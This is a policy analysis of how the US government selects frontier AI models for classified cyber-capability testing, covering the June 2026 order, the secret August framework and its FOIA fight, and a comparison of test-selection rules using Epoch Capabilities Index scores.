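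CAISI's role is unclear. The agencies had to consult its parent, NIST, when they designed the benchmark and the framework. But NIST is not among the bodies the NSA director must consult about a particular model, even though CAISI has been testing unreleased models since 2024.

The same circular problem arises between the third and fifth steps. The order provides for access to covered models, but the NSA needs evidence to decide whether a model is covered. The order doesn't specify whether the developer should hand over the model for this decision, run the benchmark itself or describe its own results. If a description is enough, which models are covered depends heavily on what developers choose to report.

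The process also starts with the developer. The order lets a company ask about its model but doesn't require it to, and it doesn't direct the NSA to search for models whose developers haven't asked. A company that underestimates what its model can do might never ask.

Officials can change the threshold without asking Congress. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, presumes that the order tells officials to "maintain" the benchmark so that it can keep up with frontier models as they advance. It contrasts this with the European Union's public criteria. Officials can change a secret threshold quickly, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they had raised it because the danger had changed or because they had too many models to test.

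### What is known about the August framework

Officials said they had finished the framework by the deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not even say who had seen the framework.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed on the private 4 August meeting with AI companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Several administration officials, rather than a single office, take part in each review.

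The framework also reportedly includes security rules for the review period. The model must be kept in a high-security facility, only some employees may use it, and detailed logs must record who has had access. These rules address developers' fear of leaks, but they don't help anyone decide which models to review.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. The government is then more likely to test the version people will use, but it loses the early warning that tests during training could provide. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commented on a draft. According to the report, they wanted to compare versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

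Accounts differ on how much the companies knew before the meeting. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details. Both accounts could be right if three of the companies had seen a draft but not the final text.

The exemption now appears to cover open-weight models in general, not only Chinese ones. Bloomberg's report left some doubt about this, but Axios described an exclusion for all open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported an exemption without limiting it to China.

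### The attempt to get the framework published

The order classified the benchmark but not the framework, as Axios noted in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, therefore requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued on the group's behalf that officials were choosing, without legislation to authorize it, which companies could release products. The White House has always described the scheme as voluntary.

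A White House spokesperson said officials were not "going to broadcast" documents just because they were unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. On 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

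The government had to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of 30 records, which total 60 pages. One is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for national security secrets, so it apparently now treats at least some of the framework as classified. Bot Mutiny is a small website, but it links to the government's letter, and The Information reported the same refusal.

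Another 28 of the records are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials seem to have treated at least one model as covered more than a month before they finished the framework. The list doesn't show how many models they treated as covered or which ones.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November, and no official text appears to have come out since.

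### A step change or a fixed level?

After Trump signed the order, the White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", PBS reported. David Sacks said everyone in his discussions had agreed that the order would apply only to "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", like Mythos, and not to a routine update such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8.

Mowshowitz did not read the order that way. He also thought Opus 4.8 was substantially better than 4.7 at cyber tasks, though the gain was far smaller than the jump to Mythos. The order's text supports his reading, because it refers to a threshold that a model meets and does not mention how much the model has improved. But officials set that threshold and could place it so high that only models like Mythos meet it. That would produce much of what Sacks described.

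The two readings can select different models. Suppose a model scores 50 on a cyber benchmark and its developer then releases five updates, each six points better than the last. A rule with a fixed threshold of 70 would first apply to the fourth update, which scores 74. A rule that covered only jumps of ten points or more would never apply, even though the final version scores 80. Comparing each update with the last version the government tested would solve this problem, because the second update would be 12 points better than the original.

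The weakness of a fixed threshold is instead that nearly every minor update meets it once most leading models score above 70, and the five large American developers release about 40 models a year. Sacks's reading would keep the workload down and let the government concentrate on new dangers instead of repeatedly confirming old ones.

The August framework may also require a covered model to be "state of the art". If so, a model as capable as Mythos could be covered one year but not the next, once better models had appeared. A criminal who used the later model would get the same hacking skills. That might matter little if companies had already fixed the weaknesses it could exploit, but more if it came from a company with poorer safeguards.

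OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News. That fits both readings, because Astra was a large advance on general benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 is more informative. Its name suggests a routine update, yet American officials reportedly wanted to review it before UK AISI did. This suggests that the officials were interested in more than step changes, although the request may not have come under the June order.

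PBS also quoted Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who called the order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about which models would qualify. The dispute supports his concern. Five months after the order, outsiders could not tell whether Sacks's reading had become policy. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models among the questions the administration had left unanswered.

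### Who should know the threshold?

Dean Ball called the decision to classify the details "egregious". He pointed out that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training would meet the threshold. Without knowing that, they couldn't plan for a review or warn their managers that one was likely.

Ball also guessed that the secrecy was meant to hide officials' failure to agree on anything better than a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. He offered no evidence, and the order calls for a test of cyber abilities, which a compute threshold would not provide. But nobody outside the process can check whether he was right.

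One good reason to keep the test questions secret is that developers who had them could train a model to pass or fail. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepted that secrecy also stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But she objected that smaller companies and outside researchers would have no way of knowing where the threshold was or whether officials applied it consistently.

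The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. A developer that knew the exact score could aim just below it, so some secrecy makes cheating harder. But the government also needs developers to come forward, and a company that doesn't know roughly what the threshold is has to ask about every model or guess. Large companies can ask officials they already know. Semafor expected the choice to be harder for companies that had not been briefed, whose models officials are also most likely to overlook.

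Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* sensibly argued that the government could withhold details that might help an attacker, but had no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model. The government could publish a description such as "can break into a well-defended company network without human help" and keep the test network secret.

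Semafor's *View* was less worried about the secrecy. It argued that the science of AI safety was too young for the government to have a proper safety test to hide, and that the reviews were mainly meant to give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, which it would reasonably want to keep private. This explains the secrecy but is a weaker justification for it, because even a government that only wants a head start needs to hear about every model that could surprise it.

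Samuel Hammond proposed a portal that would let developers use a secret NSA test while protecting its questions. A start-up could use the portal without knowing the threshold or having contacts in government. Hammond pointed out that developers already publish results on biological and cyber risk without revealing the questions.

He would have preferred to base the work at CAISI, which could publish reports with a confidential annex, because he thought review by a spy agency could make foreign customers distrust American models. Mowshowitz agreed that CAISI should run the tests. He accepted keeping the test questions secret but thought that hiding the results and the general design was much more dangerous and gained little.

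An open portal would need rules against repeated attempts. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run and is above the threshold 80% of the time. A developer that submitted the model ten times and could choose which result counted would have an 89% chance of at least one score below the threshold. The NSA could prevent this by counting the highest score. The NSA would also have to decide whether foreign developers could use the portal, since an adversary could use it to measure how well its own hacking model worked.

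A portal doesn't help if a developer refuses to submit its model, and it can't correct mistakes in the benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists wants independent research centres to assess the standard, partly to catch such mistakes. At present, nobody outside the agencies has both the expertise and the access to notice if the test misses dangerous models.

### Dangers outside cyber

The June order's benchmark measures only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, and the NSA director would have no reason under the order to designate it. The framework's reported wording, "national security risks", sounds broad enough to include biology, but the order provides no biological test.

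In the screening example, suppose that four of the six significant models are dangerous because of their cyber abilities and two only because of their knowledge of biology. A cyber test that catches 90% of the first group finds an average of 3.6 models and leaves 2.4 undetected, including both biology models. Even if the test flagged a biology model by mistake, a full cyber test would not reveal the danger.

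In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. A cyber threshold might select Claude for testing anyway, because it is a general-purpose model that is also good at cyber tasks, but it would be much more likely to miss a specialised biology model.

CAISI's standing agreements partly fill the gap, since its testing includes biological and chemical risks. But the agreements cover only the developers that have signed them, and most companies that build specialised biology models do not build leading chatbots.

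Adding a screening test for biology would be the obvious remedy, but it would create more work. If two tests each wrongly flag 15% of ordinary models, independently of each other, about 28% of those models (1 − 0.85^2) are flagged by at least one. In the example, that is about 15 of the 54 ordinary models, compared with eight for the cyber test alone. The biology specialists could take the models flagged only by their test, so the cyber team's workload would not have to grow.

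## How do a count and a selection rule compare on the same releases?

A promise to test two models every 180 days would have required four tests between October 2025 and September 2026, and two OpenAI launches would have met it. A rule to test any model clearly better than its developer's last tested one would have required 12 tests across five developers. Neither would have reliably led to a test of Mythos Preview, because it had no public score on the index used for this comparison.

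### The models that set records

The comparison uses the models that led the Epoch Capabilities Index from 7 October 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. The index uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so analysts can estimate a model's score from only some of the benchmarks.

Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds models or benchmarks, so the table gives two editions of the scores and includes every model that set a record in either.

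| Model | Release date | Mid-2026 edition | 1 September edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.8 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 155.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.6 | 155.0 (not a record) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 156.2 |
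| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.2 | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.6 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 (not a record) | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | – | 166 or 167 (later updates) |

Most scores moved by less than a point between editions, but Fable 5's rose by one and a half. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, ProPakistani reported that it had taken the record from GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160. GPT-5.5 Pro led again in the mid-2026 edition, and Fable 5 retook the lead in the September edition.

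The last row is the least certain. Epoch gave both 166 and 167 for Astra in September, and either figure could shift by a point relative to the older scores. The list could also be missing a record set between 1 September, when the second edition's data end, and Astra's release on 3 September.

### Five rules applied to the same period

The results below use the September edition and assume that developers submit every model a rule selects.

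| Rule | Tests | Models selected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models every 180 days | 4 | Any four, two in each period |
| Every new record | 11 | All those in the list except Opus 4.6 |
| At least 2 points above the last record | 4 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-6 Astra |
| At least 3 points above the last model tested | 4 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-6 Astra |
| At least 3 points above the same developer's last tested model | 12 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta |

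The count is the easiest to meet. The first 180 days run to 5 April 2026 and include eight of the 12 listed models. A tester could meet the target with just GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, both released on 11 December. In the second period, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, both released on 23 April, would be enough, and the tester would not have to examine Fable 5 or Astra. The 2024 target had the same weakness, when models were released more slowly.

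Testing every model that set a record would avoid that gap, but it would waste effort on small improvements. GPT-5.4, for example, scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.3 Codex. Nine of the 11 record-setting models came from OpenAI, and the rule would exclude xAI and Meta because their models never led the index during the period.

### How gradual gains escape a step rule

Testing only models that beat the last record by at least two points would reduce the work, but it would miss small gains, as would David Sacks's reading of the June order. In the mid-2026 edition, the record rose 5.2 points, from 153.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) to 158.6 (GPT-5.5), in seven steps of less than two points each. That gain equals more than four months of progress at the recent rate. A tester following the rule would have examined nothing between 18 November and 23 April, when GPT-5.5 Pro made a large enough jump.

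The September edition gives a different result because it puts GPT-5.4 Pro just over two points above GPT-5.4. Whether the tester waits five months or less than four therefore depends on a small change in scoring.

Developers could also exploit the rule by splitting a launch. In the mid-2026 edition, GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points above the previous record, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 1.7 points above GPT-5.4. Neither qualified, although together they raised the record by 2.1 points in one day. Nothing suggests that OpenAI released two versions to avoid qualifying, but such a rule would give developers a reason to do so. Officials could prevent this by comparing the best model in each launch with the best model available the day before.

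A cumulative rule deals with the larger problem by comparing each new model with the last one tested. Starting from GPT-5 at 150.0, a three-point rule selects Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1, then the next model to reach 156.1.

Scoring errors also matter less under this rule. Gemini 3 Pro qualified by less than a tenth of a point. If it had scored slightly lower, the tester would have skipped it but examined GPT-5.2 just over three weeks later, because the earlier gain would still have counted. Under the step rule, a gain that narrowly fails to qualify doesn't count toward later releases.

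The cumulative rule also limits the workload:

maximum tests per year ≈ yearly rise in the record ÷ required gain

If the record rises by 14 points a year, a three-point rule requires at most about five tests a year, and a two-point rule about seven. These limits hold only if one office follows a single sequence of records.

Requiring a larger gain reduces the tester's work but can miss an important model. With a six-point rule, the tester would examine GPT-5.3 Codex and Fable 5 but skip Astra, which was about four points above Fable 5. Yet Astra was the first OpenAI model that the company classed at its "Critical" level for cyber risk. With a five-point rule, Astra would qualify with a score of 167 but not 166.

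Even the three-point rule could have missed Astra. If another developer had released a model scoring 165 on 2 September, the tester would have examined it, and Astra, at 167, would have scored only two points higher.

### Comparing each developer with itself

The three-point rule skips Fable 5 because GPT-5.5 Pro had nearly the same score. But testing an OpenAI model reveals little about Anthropic's safeguards, and two models with the same general score can have different dangerous abilities. Comparing each developer's models separately solves part of this problem. The table starts from each company's best model before 7 October 2025 and treats versions launched on the same day as one.

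| Developer | Starting model and score | Models selected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 150.0 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 146.9 | Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Fable 5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 145.8 | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4, 146.9 | Grok 4.20, Grok 4.6 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 133.0 | Muse Spark |

The rule selects 12 models in 11 months, only one more than testing every record-setting model would, and the tests are much better spread. This would slightly exceed the ten or so thorough tests a year that CAISI could carry out in 2026. The rule also covers a company that is catching up after falling behind, as Meta was with Muse Spark. It cannot be applied to a newcomer, which has no earlier tested model to compare with.

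### What a general score can miss

The scores are too uncertain for officials to treat a fraction of a point as meaningful. In the September data, the 90% ranges of consecutive record-setters overlap wherever Epoch AI published them. A difference accumulated over several launches is more convincing. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's range was 151.3 to 155.1, well below GPT-5.5 Pro's range of 159.0 to 164.9.

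The lack of a score for Mythos Preview is a more serious weakness. The mid-2026 edition lists an early version of the model without a score, and the September edition omits the model. Anthropic (2026) used its own version of the index in its safety report on the model, and the day after publication it changed the wording to distinguish that version from Epoch's public one. Because the versions differ, Anthropic's figures can't simply be added to the table.

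A specialised index did show a large jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index and estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners in April was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Some observers had dismissed Anthropic's claims because the early version was close to GPT-5.5. A government tester could make the same mistake by testing an unfinished model and never testing the final one.

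Even a cyber index can cover the wrong skill. Most of the benchmarks measured whether a model could build an attack from a known weakness, rather than find new weaknesses. Epoch found that no public benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code was still hard enough for the best models. The number of serious weaknesses recorded by 21 organisations rose sharply after Mythos Preview arrived, to 262% above the 2025 baseline in May. But the organisations were also spending much more on looking for them, so the model may not explain the whole rise.

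General scores can also mislead in ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' specialised scores with their general ones. A tester worried about hacking should care more about the software result, but the weaker mathematics result partly offsets it in the general index.

Public scores also depend on which version the evaluator could use. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that Fable 5 refused some prompts, which evaluators could send to the older Opus 4.8 instead. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in one index, so the result measured the two models together rather than Fable 5’s full ability. Independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5, which was restricted.

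Most scores become available too late to help decide which models to test before release, but Epoch's data include versions of GPT-5.5 labelled "pre-release", and one outside evaluator tested Fable 5 before launch. A government could not apply the rules above by waiting for a public leaderboard, but it could require access before release to run its own screening test.

### Building a combined rule

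A better rule would combine access to developers, early information about their plans, and tests of several dangerous abilities. Some of the steps below are already in use, but no government appears to have adopted all of them.

Officials should first seek a standing agreement with every developer that could plausibly produce a significant model in the next year, including companies a few months behind the leader. CAISI already has agreements with five American companies. A developer could sign and then withhold its best model, so each agreement should state which models it covers and require the developer to explain any omission.

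In the second step, the developer would tell officials when it expects to start giving outsiders access to each major release, ideally at least 45 days ahead. That would leave time to arrange access before a 30-day test. The European Union already requires notice when a developer learns that a model will cross its compute threshold, while the American order of June 2026 only invites developers to consult officials.

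A developer could avoid a notice rule by calling a large advance a minor update. The duty to give notice should therefore depend on test results as well as on what the developer calls the release. A developer would give notice if its own tests showed a gain of a stated size since its last government test, or if it planned to replace its main model. It could still run weak tests, so officials would need to repeat some of them.

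The third step is a screening test for every notified model. UK AISI has piloted such tests, and officials could run them through the portal Samuel Hammond proposed. The tests should cover cyber, biological and chemical abilities separately.

A developer could submit an early or deliberately weakened version of its model. Officials could require it to confirm which version it submitted, then repeat the screening test on the final model. The government would still depend on the developer's honesty unless it could compare the submitted and final versions directly.

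Outside evaluators are beginning to get the access needed for such comparisons. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had agreed to share training checkpoints, source code and internal test data with four firms when an evaluation required them. One of the firms, Apollo Research, would examine some unreleased models. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and the agreement does not give CAISI the same access.

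In the fourth step, a model would get a full test if it crossed a fixed danger threshold or if its cumulative gain since its developer's last full test reached a set size. The June order uses the first condition for cyber ability, and UK AISI's pilot uses something like the second, but neither government has published a cumulative rule like the one tested above.

Suppose a model gets a full test if it reaches the danger threshold of 70 on a cyber test or the cumulative trigger of a ten-point gain. A model that rises from 40 to 51 gets a full test because it has gained 11 points. A newcomer that scores 72 also gets one, even though it has no earlier score. A developer might aim for 69 or a gain of nine points to avoid a full test, so the tester should also examine some models just below the cut-offs.

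Selecting a model for testing is separate from deciding whether it may be released. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release, without giving CAISI the power to block the model. Khan (2026) pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the proposal did not define "severe risk", a term on which several duties depended. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stronger system, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing. Both proposals would need a clear selection rule.

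Newcomers need a fifth provision, under which the tester could reserve two full tests a year for developers it has never examined and pay for them itself. This would address Khan's concern that compulsory evaluations could act as a toll on start-ups entering the frontier. None of the schemes described so far appears to reserve tests in this way. A large company could try to claim a reserved test through a subsidiary, so officials should treat companies under common ownership as one developer.

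The final part is a public list of models that qualified for a full test but did not get one. Each entry would give the developer, the release date and a short reason, such as "developer declined" or "tester had no capacity". Officials could withhold test results and delay an entry until after launch. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI publishes such a list.

Officials could make the list look better by raising the threshold or exempting a group of models. They should therefore list exempt models separately and publish the date and general reason for each change, though classified details could remain secret. A developer could keep a model off the list by never notifying officials, but outsiders could still check the list against public releases.

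### A deadline for each qualifying model

The 2024 target set one deadline for all testing. A combined rule would set a separate deadline for each qualifying model, so the tester would have to produce one result per qualifying model, and none if no model qualified in six months.

Suppose the tester receives working access on 1 May and has 30 days, so the final result is due on 31 May. It completes the screening test by 6 May, and the model qualifies for a full test. If the developer's access system fails for four days, the deadline moves to 4 June. A limit on such pauses, perhaps ten days in total, would stop the tester from extending the work indefinitely.

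Before setting a launch date, the developer would know the latest date the test was likely to finish. If it released the model on 20 May, the public list would record that it had launched before the test finished. If the tester missed the deadline despite having access, the list would record that instead. A missed count doesn't show whether the developer or the tester was responsible.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer could release the model once the deadline passed, even if CAISI had not finished testing it. Khan warned that the rule's effectiveness would then depend on CAISI having enough staff and tools. Khan's objection is strong, but removing the deadline would allow unlimited delays, as the June order does by leaving deadlines out.

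As a rough estimate, three teams could have tested the 12 models selected by the same-developer rule. If each 30-day test had started exactly 30 days before release, at most three would have overlapped, on some days in November 2025, February 2026 and August 2026. Earlier access for partners would have changed the dates and could have created more overlap.

Officials could then report both the share of qualifying models tested by their deadlines and the share eventually tested. If nine of the 12 tests finished on time, two finished late and one developer refused, the figures would be 75% and 92%. Reporting only the second figure would hide that two of the results came too late to influence the launches.

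Calendar deadlines still suit one-time tasks, such as hiring an auditor under the White House accord, but developers do not release models on a fixed schedule.

### Keeping a count as a minimum

A count still protects against a selection rule that picks too few models. If officials had used a six-point cumulative gain as the threshold, they would have tested only two models from the list. A minimum of four full tests a year would have required them to choose at least two more. It would also keep specialists in practice during a quiet period.

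The minimum should specify how many launches and developers the tests must cover, as well as how many models. For example, officials could require four full tests of separate launches from at least three developers. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro would then count as one launch. If only two developers agreed to take part, the office would have to report the shortfall rather than count more versions from those two.

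The main danger of a minimum is that Congress will fund only that many tests. An office funded for four tests could meet its minimum while leaving eight qualifying models untested. Its budget should cover the expected number of qualifying models, with some spare capacity for busy periods.

If fewer than four models qualify, the tester should fill the remaining places with the models that came closest to the cut-off. Claude Opus 4.8 would have been a good candidate in May 2026 because it was 2.7 points above Opus 4.6, just short of the three-point cut-off. Anthropic released Fable 5 less than two weeks later.
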